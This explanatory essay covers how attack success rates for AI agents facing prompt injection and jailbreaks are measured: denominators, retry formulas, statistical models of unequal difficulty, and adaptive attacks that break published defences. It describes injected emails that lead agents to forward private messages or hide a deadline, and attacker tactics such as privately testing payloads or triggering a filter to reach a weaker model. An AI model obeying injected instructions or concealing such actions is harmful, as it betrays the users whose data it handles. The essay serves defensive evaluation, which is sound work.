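# Setting acceptable attack success rates for AI agents facing adaptive attackers

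## What an attack success rate counts

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or using a web browser. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from people other than its user, and some of them write text meant to take control of the agent. Developers test their agents against such attacks before release, and some now publish the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They rarely say how low the ASR must be for an agent to be safe enough to release. Any such threshold depends on the rate's denominator, which varies among published figures even though they are all called ASR.

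### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, and one email from an attacker contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The assistant has to read that email to summarise it. A language model receives the user's request and the email's contents as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words carry the user's authority, so it may treat the attacker's text as an instruction. If it does, it forwards the messages and may still deliver a good summary.

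The example comes from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model. The technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. The attacker does not have to steal anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an inbox scenario in which a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing odd and misses the deadline.

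The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak, wording a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) separates safety, which concerns harm that arises without an attacker, from security, which concerns harm that somebody intends. By these definitions, jailbreaking and prompt injection are both security problems. Whether the attacker is the user largely determines what a provider can do about the attacker afterwards.

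A jailbreaker on a hosted service works through an account. The provider has the account details and a transcript containing the forbidden request, and can close the account, though the jailbreaker can open another with some effort each time. After a prompt injection, the account in the provider's records belongs to the victim, and closing it would only harm the victim further. The attacker appears as an email address, a web page or a comment in a code repository, all of which are easy to abandon, and may never have dealt with the provider. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but a provider that detects a hostile email usually doesn't learn who was behind it.

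A model's resistance to malicious users is also a poor guide to its resistance to prompt injection. When Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer tasks, as a malicious user might, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%. In a computer-use test, however, an automated attacker's prompt injections succeeded in 2.25% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards.

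Figures like these come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find and measure its weaknesses. The attackers may be people or programs. Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Each scenario specified a harmless task for the agent, a place where the attacker could insert text, a harmful action the attacker tried to cause, and criteria for success. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human guidance.

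### Three percentages from one test

An attack success rate is a fraction, with successful attacks on top and something else underneath. The choice of the lower number can change the result several times over. Take an invented test with ten scenarios and 20 attempts at each:

| Scenario | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an inbox | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Each of nine other tasks | 20 | 0 | 0% |
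| All ten together | 200 | 6 | 3% |

The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, here 6 out of 200, or 3%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 1 out of 10, or 10%. Within that one scenario, the attacker succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%, which is the rate that would matter to an attacker who already knows about the inbox weakness.

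Suppose instead that the six successes had been spread across six scenarios. The attempt-level rate would still be 3%, but the scenario-level rate would be 60%, and in each broken scenario the attacker would have succeeded only one time in 20. A developer would want to respond differently to these two results, because the first suggests a specific flaw to find and repair, while the second suggests a slight weakness in most scenarios.

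Real results can look like the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, which works out to 15 of 2,800. All 15 were in the same scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, or 7%, and in 7.5% of attempts within that scenario, about fourteen times the rate across all attempts.

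The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. In the September version of that test, two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by attempts (0.07% against 0.18%) but worse by scenarios (two broken against one). Anthropic treats the gap in attempts as noise, which is surely right with counts this small. But a company that promised only to keep "the attack success rate" below some level could pick whichever rate suited it.

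The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dividing successes by tries gives 3.2%, and dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. The researchers use tries, and their rates run from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody judged the tries that participants chose not to submit, so the count leaves out any successes among them. Removing duplicates also discards repeat uses of the same text against the same model in the same scenario. That is reasonable for counting distinct attacks, but a real attacker would keep reusing a text that worked.

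### What has to stand beside the number

Interpreting an attack success rate requires knowing the attacker's goal, the attack budget, which safeguards were on, and how the testers judged success.

The attacker's goal matters because every success counts equally, regardless of how much damage it would do. Getting an agent to mark an email as read counts the same as getting it to send out a company's correspondence. Anthropic reports that it checked by hand the attacks that succeeded in its September browser tests and found them all in low-severity scenarios, which readers could not have learned from the percentage.

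The attack budget is the attempts, money, time and knowledge that an attacker is assumed to have. Villa and colleagues define security in a similar way. They list what the attacker can do (see the model's internals, tamper with its training data, insert text while it works) and judge the system only against an attacker with those abilities. Test results also need to be judged against the abilities the attackers had. Participants in the competition saw the whole conversation leading up to their insertion and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and real attackers seldom know that much. But participants controlled only one piece of one source and the agent took a single turn, so they could not follow up on a partial success. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the world.

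Because one success is enough to count a scenario as broken, more attempts can raise the scenario-level rate but never lower it. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario in its coding and computer-use tests but 10 in its browser tests, so the scenario-level rates from the two groups aren't comparable. The budget should also account for the attacker's skill. When Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, its attempt-level rate against Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

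A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as a filter on incoming content or a check on outgoing actions. Attack success rates can depend heavily on whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, "got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". That figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. In the same test, attackers broke 81 of 129 scenarios, or 63%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, they succeeded in 0.08% of attempts. Two months later, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a test of 129 browser scenarios with those safeguards on, and The Decoder published an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With the safeguards off, attackers had broken 11 of the 129. The figure with safeguards is the relevant one for a customer, because Anthropic never runs this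 product without at least some of them. The figure without them is more useful to someone who wants to know how much protection would be left if an attacker got past the filters.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Anthropic has a filter that catches requests resembling cyberattacks and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 was tested without the filter in July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts. With the filter in September, the rate was 2.68%, probably because the older model, which is easier to inject, was answering 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 had a rate of about 0.3% in both months, and none of its requests were passed to another model. The filter, which protects against malicious users, therefore seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to attacks on honest ones, and testers who looked at the model alone would have missed this.

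The attack success rate also depends on how attacks are judged. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on several criteria, always including concealment. The attack needed a score above 7 on each criterion. If an agent forwarded the private messages and then mentioned this in its summary, the attack could fail the second check. This makes sense for a study of hidden attacks, but the published rate may be lower than the rate at which agents did the harmful thing, and telling users afterward does little to help them once their messages have been sent. The researchers chose the threshold of 7 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A stricter or looser threshold would have produced different rates from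 the same transcripts.

The testers' method of attack matters just as much. A static test uses a fixed set of prewritten attacks, and Anthropic warns that a good score on one can give false reassurance, since a model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures, as a real attacker with enough time would.

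### From a percentage to a decision

An attacker can write one hostile email and send it to a thousand inboxes. Similarly, Anthropic says that a single text hidden in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, and that the attacker does not have to choose a target.

In the invented test, an attacker who sent randomly chosen attacks to a thousand agents, spread evenly over the ten tasks, could expect about 30 successes. An attacker who knew that the agents were weak at summarising inboxes would aim all thousand attacks at that task and expect about 300. If the six successes had all come from one wording that works every time, that wording would succeed against all thousand agents. The attempt-level rate is 3% in all three cases. An attacker who fails can also try again, usually with little effort.

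OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports, so requiring an attack success rate of zero may mean never releasing an agent. Deciding what rate would justify deployment involves considering that attackers retry and that one hidden payload can reach every agent that reads a page.

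## How retries raise the attacker's chances

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so the probability of success within k attempts is

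1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

When the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is small, it is roughly k times p, the success rate per attempt, so ten attempts at 0.1% give about a 1% chance. The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding after about 0.7/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. A developer who cuts the rate tenfold forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That helps a great deal if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but very little if a script can make the attempts overnight.

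### Checking the formula against test results

Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark measures the effect of retries directly, giving the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The version Anthropic used in July 2026 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, all written by human red-teamers and selected because they worked well across several models. Each attempt uses one of these prewritten attacks. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while other companies' models ran as publicly available, with any safeguards that includes.

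Anthropic reported results from a larger version in September. Two older results cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports a computer-use result for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts. The table compares the measured figures with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

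| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
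| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts a higher success rate than was measured in every row. Rounding could explain the gap only for Fable 5.1, where attacks succeeded in 5 of its 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. With that figure, the formula gives 1.05%, almost exactly the measured result, but five successes are too few to distinguish one curve from another. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and for the tests that allowed 100 or 200 attempts.

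The last row suggests that the reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and breaking 11 of 14 gives 78.6%. If the Opus 4.6 test used the same 14, three of them withstood 200 attempts by an attacker who succeeded 17.8% of the time on average. That would be very unlikely if every scenario were equally hard to break.

Another problem is that the same model's rate can change between test runs. In the two Opus 5 rows, the 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and the September run also included the filters that pass some requests to older models. A release limit of 3% within 15 attempts would have allowed Opus 5 in July and blocked it in September. Fable 5.1 did best in September. Most of the successful attacks against it were in computer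 use, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its successor, which Anthropic released in November, so these rates are for the previous version.

### Why the average misleads

The formula applies one p to every task. In the July computer-use test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one scenario of 14, in 7.5% of attempts. Suppose that the other 13 scenarios are unbreakable. Two hundred failures in each don't prove that, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The attacker's chances are then as follows:

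| Attempts | Formula, using the 0.54% average | Task picked at random | The weak task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 42% | 7.1% | over 99.9% |

After 100 attempts, the formula gives a 42% chance of success. An attacker who faces a randomly picked task has a 7.1% chance, because further attempts achieve nothing in 13 cases out of 14. An attacker who knows which task is weak is nearly certain to succeed.

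When difficulty varies across scenarios, applying the formula to the average p overestimates the average chance of success within k attempts, as it does for every measured figure above. A developer could therefore use it as a cautious upper bound on that average, but not on the chance of success in each scenario. Attackers can often choose the scenario, and for the weak task in this example the formula's estimate is far too low.

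The coding test had almost the same attempt-level success rate, 0.56%, but its successes were distributed differently. That rate works out to 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. If all 40 had been equally hard, 200 attempts at each should have produced at least one success in about 27. In the 13 scenarios where the attacker did succeed, it succeeded in 1.7% of attempts on average. At that rate, it would have a 16% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 54% in the weak computer-use task. Two products with nearly identical attack success rates can therefore pose very different risks to their most exposed users.

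An agent's settings can also create weak tasks. In Anthropic's July results, Opus 5 appeared slightly more resistant to attack without extended reasoning than with it. Gray Swan later found that the runs labeled as having no extended reasoning had used it. After correcting the error, Anthropic reported that turning reasoning off raised the attack success rate in computer use from 0.18% to 3.57% and the number of broken scenarios from one to four.

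The chance of success can also vary between attempts at a single task, depending on which model answers. In September's coding test, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic's cyber filter had rerouted 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An attacker who learned what triggers the filter might be able to get the weaker model on purpose, and every attempt would then have a 9.77% chance of success.

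### A model of unequal difficulty

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the single p with a range of probabilities, in a method called SABER. They studied jailbreaks in which the attacker keeps varying a forbidden request until the model complies, but the mathematics could apply equally to prompt injection.

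1. Each request has its own success probability θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next.
2. Across requests, θ follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, as it often was in their data, the curve rises steeply towards zero, meaning that many requests almost never work.
3. A request fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken after N attempts. For large N, the share is close to C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions.
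4. Success within N attempts is therefore about 1 − C × N^(−α).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same number, 10^α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values the researchers use in a simulation, the average success rate per attempt is 9.1%, and 27% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. If every request had the same p of 9.1%, fewer than one in 10,000 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

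The value of α depends on the hardest requests, those with θ close to zero. After many attempts, the attacker has broken all the easy requests, and how fast the attacker breaks the rest depends on how many are nearly impossible and how many are only difficult. An average over all requests contains almost no information about this mix.

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the values that make those counts most likely. To predict the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, the version that usually worked best then multiplies the measured share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share after 1,000 is 16%. When predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, the method was off by an average of 1.66 percentage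 points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A naive baseline was off by 12.04 points.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes simple changes to the text did worse than a method called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who tested each attack only once would have misjudged which was more dangerous when the attacker has fifteen attempts. The researchers caution that α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a developer who changes any of these has to measure α and β again.

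### Growth does not follow one fixed power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap and escapes when a random jolt carries it over a barrier. Here the trap is the model's tendency to refuse. Each request has a baseline barrier, and each rewording of it adds another barrier of random height. The probability that a given rewording works is

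p = e^(−a − h/T)

capped at 1, where a is the request's baseline barrier, h is the height that comes with the rewording, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. The baselines follow a bell curve across requests, and the heights follow an exponential distribution whose rate also varies between requests. Five numbers describe the whole model: the mean and spread of the baselines, the mean and spread of the (logarithms of the) rates, and the correlation between the two.

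In Biroli's model, the success probabilities of different requests roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution. The exponent, which SABER treats as fixed, therefore grows with the number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the open models he tested, his formula and fitted values give an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. About 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. A developer who assumed the exponent stayed at 0.5 would expect 3.7% to remain after 10,000, but Biroli's formula gives about 0.4%. If he is right, a power law with a fixed exponent makes a model look safer than it is, and the error grows with further extrapolation.

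Biroli fitted the five numbers on up to 100 rewordings per request and correctly predicted the results at 10,000. The predictions also held for requests he had left out of the fit and under a second automated judge. Earlier researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to faster, exponential growth. He attributes this to small test sets, in which eventually only the hardest request is left, so there is a single p again and the first formula in this section applies.

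His evidence comes from five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies sell as agents. Most of his "rewordings" were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do to a hosted model, though he found the same structure with random changes to characters. The mathematical model excludes attackers who learn from their failures. SABER's own test covered only a tenfold extrapolation, over which a drifting exponent causes limited error, so its good accuracy there doesn't show that the exponent stays constant. A developer extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000 would be prudent to assume that the exponent rises.

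### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

SABER and the trap model describe what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. A deployed model also receives a huge number of different requests, and the worst of them may be much worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst would be.

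The researchers start by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny but measurable even if the model never misbehaved in the test, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. The researchers then look only at the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, suggests how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. The researchers fit a line to those ten and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

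Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The probability would then be 10^−2.7 (about one in 460) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1.8 (about one in 60) for the worst in 100,000. A user of the large deployment could therefore trigger, in an afternoon, a behaviour that looked like a one-in-a-million event in the small test.

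The forecast probabilities can then replace the single p in the retry formula. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ).

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual probability. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

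A tenfold error is large when a release decision depends on the forecast. If a forecast of 0.1% is "within a factor of ten", the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the first table in this section shows how different those rates are. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, even though most forecasts were much closer. The forecast is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a measurement. A forecast of trouble gives a developer good reason to look for it before release, but a reassuring forecast is weak evidence of safety.

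The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt. For accidental misbehaviour among ordinary users, a developer can approximate these conditions with data from a beta test. This is harder for prompt injection, because attackers have a strong incentive to write inputs that the test did not contain.

### Three ways to retry

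The word "retry" covers at least three activities, and each calls for a different measured rate.

**Many tries on one victim.** An attacker who wants a particular company's correspondence may send its assistant a series of hostile emails. The relevant measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds on the task this assistant performs, where k is the number of emails that can arrive before somebody notices. An average across tasks is of little use, for the reasons above. Anthropic considers its tests deliberately generous to the attacker in this respect, because repeated attempts risk detection. This is fair if somebody is watching for failed injections, but otherwise k has no obvious limit.

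An attacker may gain the most from the first few attempts. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested agents that read from workplace services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. One language model wrote the attacks, and after each failure it could use a judge's feedback to write another, up to a total of five attempts. Successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average, and 64.8% needed only one. That average leaves out scenarios in which all five attempts failed, so it does not mean that each attempt works 60% of the time. Depending on the agent's model, the attacker succeeded in 32% to 81% of the 215 scenarios. These rates are on the high side because the researchers had selected the scenarios using one of the tested models and counted partial successes.

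In a smaller comparison of 96 cases, Dingeto and Leeney separated the effect of retrying from the effect of learning. Retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and adapting the attack to feedback added another 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −4 to +21). Because that interval includes zero, 96 cases are too few to show that adapting helped within five attempts. An attacker with more attempts would have more failures to learn from.

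When an attacker puts hostile text on a public web page, every agent that reads it gives the attacker another try. The expected number of victims is that text's success rate per reading multiplied by its exposure, meaning the number of times it reaches deployed agents in a given period. Among the published figures, the benchmark's one-attempt rate is closest to this per-reading rate, but it averages over more than a thousand attacks, and an attacker would plant the most effective one.

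When many agents read the same text, whether their responses are independent affects how much the number of victims varies, but not the expected number. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page whose hidden text has a 1% attack success rate. If their responses are independent, about 100 agents will fall victim, and the number will rarely be far from that. If instead the text has a 1% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. Agents that run the same model with the same safeguards are probably closer to the second case. An attack success rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so testers also have to rerun each successful text many times and report how often it works.

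Inconsistent grading can make attacks look less repeatable than they are. Three Qualcomm researchers, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), took jailbreak prompts produced by four standard methods and judged each prompt ten times. The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when all ten judgements had to agree. The drop disappeared when they made the automated judge deterministic, so these results don't show that the attacks were unreliable. The sample was also so small that each prompt accounted for 10 percentage points in some comparisons.

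When the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful results in a row, the rate at which prompts passed all ten later judgements rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. An attacker who tests a payload for reliability before using it can therefore expect it to work more consistently.

An attacker can buy access to the same product the victim uses, set up an imitation of the victim's inbox, and test thousands of emails on it, then send the victim only the one that works. The victim's logs then contain one hostile email and no failed attempts, so the argument that retrying leads to detection is much weaker, although the provider might still notice the testing on the attacker's own account. Anthropic's remaining argument is that the attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent, so the imitation may be poor.

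The rate that matters is how often the chosen attack works on its first use against the real target, after a private search of a stated size. Anthropic's coding tests come close to measuring this. Gray Swan trains Shade on the scenarios in the test, using older Claude models as targets, and makes no further changes to it before attacking the new model. A real attacker would practice on an imitation of the target's scenarios, so training and testing Shade on the same scenarios amounts to assuming that the imitation is perfect.

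How much an attacker gains from searching in private depends on why attempts succeed. Suppose 0.01% of attempts succeed, and the attacker makes 10,000 of them in private. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If one wording in 10,000 works every time, the attacker has probably found it, and in that case the single email to the victim will succeed. If all wordings are equally good and the model fails at random about once in 10,000 readings, an email that worked in private still has only a 0.01% chance of working on the victim. A test that tried each wording once would show an attack success rate of 0.01% in both cases.

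## Why fixed tests understate what a determined attacker can do

Whether an injection works usually depends more on its wording than on luck. After Gray Swan's public competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, although only 0.5% to 1.3% of all attempts against the Claude models had succeeded during the competition. Static tests leave out an attacker's private search for a good wording, which is worthwhile because the attacker can expect the result to work more than once.

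### What makes an attacker adaptive

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker, who can be a person or a program, writes a batch of texts, scores each by how close it came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. Before testing, somebody has to decide what the attacker knows, what feedback it gets and how much it may spend.

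An attacker may know the user's task, the agent's tools and the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the user's task and how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights. The attacker in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also knows the task but is not told which defences are on.

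For feedback, an attacker may have full access to the model's internals, output with probabilities attached, or only the output text. Probabilities help the attacker track progress. If a new wording raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, an attacker who sees only the agent's replies probably won't notice, but one who sees probabilities will know to keep going in that direction.

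Limits on the attacker's effort vary widely between tests. Zhang and colleagues allow 10 rounds per page, while Nasr and colleagues allow up to 800 queries per scenario in their search. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. That assumption is normal in cryptography, but it leaves open whether a real attacker would make the effort.

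Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test built on an invented conversation, in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks the agent to summarise the latest email. The attacker wrote that email, and succeeds if the agent sends the private detail to the attacker's address. Three automated attackers improve the email over many rounds. Two receive the probability of success, and the third receives only text. Google then tests the finished email on a varied set of conversations that the attacker had no access to, so the email has to work whatever the user said earlier.

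### Twelve defences that had looked secure

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some change the wording of the agent's instructions, while others retrain the model on known attacks, add a separate detector, or include a hidden check that an injected instruction should trigger. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of attacks or a generic attack program not adapted to the defence.

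The researchers attacked each defence with whichever of four methods they thought most likely to work: following the model's gradients, training an attacker model by reinforcement learning, running an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the best attempts, and asking people to break the defence. For most of the defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%.

They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks with simulated tools. The table shows the share of scenarios in which one fixed attack succeeded and the share in which the search found a successful attack within 800 queries. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and PIGuard is a detector. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and raises an alarm if the same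 tool calls appear in both runs.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who ran only that test could not have learned which defences helped, or that the search would succeed against the unprotected model in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting cut that rate to 47%, though it made almost no difference to Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

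Part of the gap comes from retrying, since the fixed attack got one try per scenario. But the search needed far fewer than 800 queries in most of the scenarios it broke, with the median number before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 across the models and defences. Knowing the defence also helped. With Llama 3.3 70B behind MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. In the detector tests, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which a commercial product would rarely reveal to its users.

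As a group, people did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, even in scenarios where someone succeeded. Only 0.2% succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini defended by Prompt Sandwiching, but a single success gives the attacker a text to reuse.

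The study left out defences in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. An injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly found that five defences held a fixed attack to a low success rate on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. A low rate on a fixed test is easier to believe when the defence limits what the agent can do than when it relies on a model to recognise an attack.

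### Adaptive attacks on newer agents

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. They first replayed each injection unchanged. If it failed, a program rewrote it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total.

Some of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one. The retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a rough upper limit on this effect. If every attempt were no more likely to succeed than the first, the average success rate within 64 attempts could not exceed the figure in the third column.

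| Agent's model | Original injection | Ceiling from retries alone | Measured within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the measured rate is so far above the ceiling that the rewritten injections must have been better than the originals. For Sonnet 5, the rate is well below the ceiling, so retrying alone could explain the rise from 2% to 31%. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that only had to corrupt the agent's answer succeeded in 41% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. When the attack had to change something in an application, the rates were 8% and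 29%.

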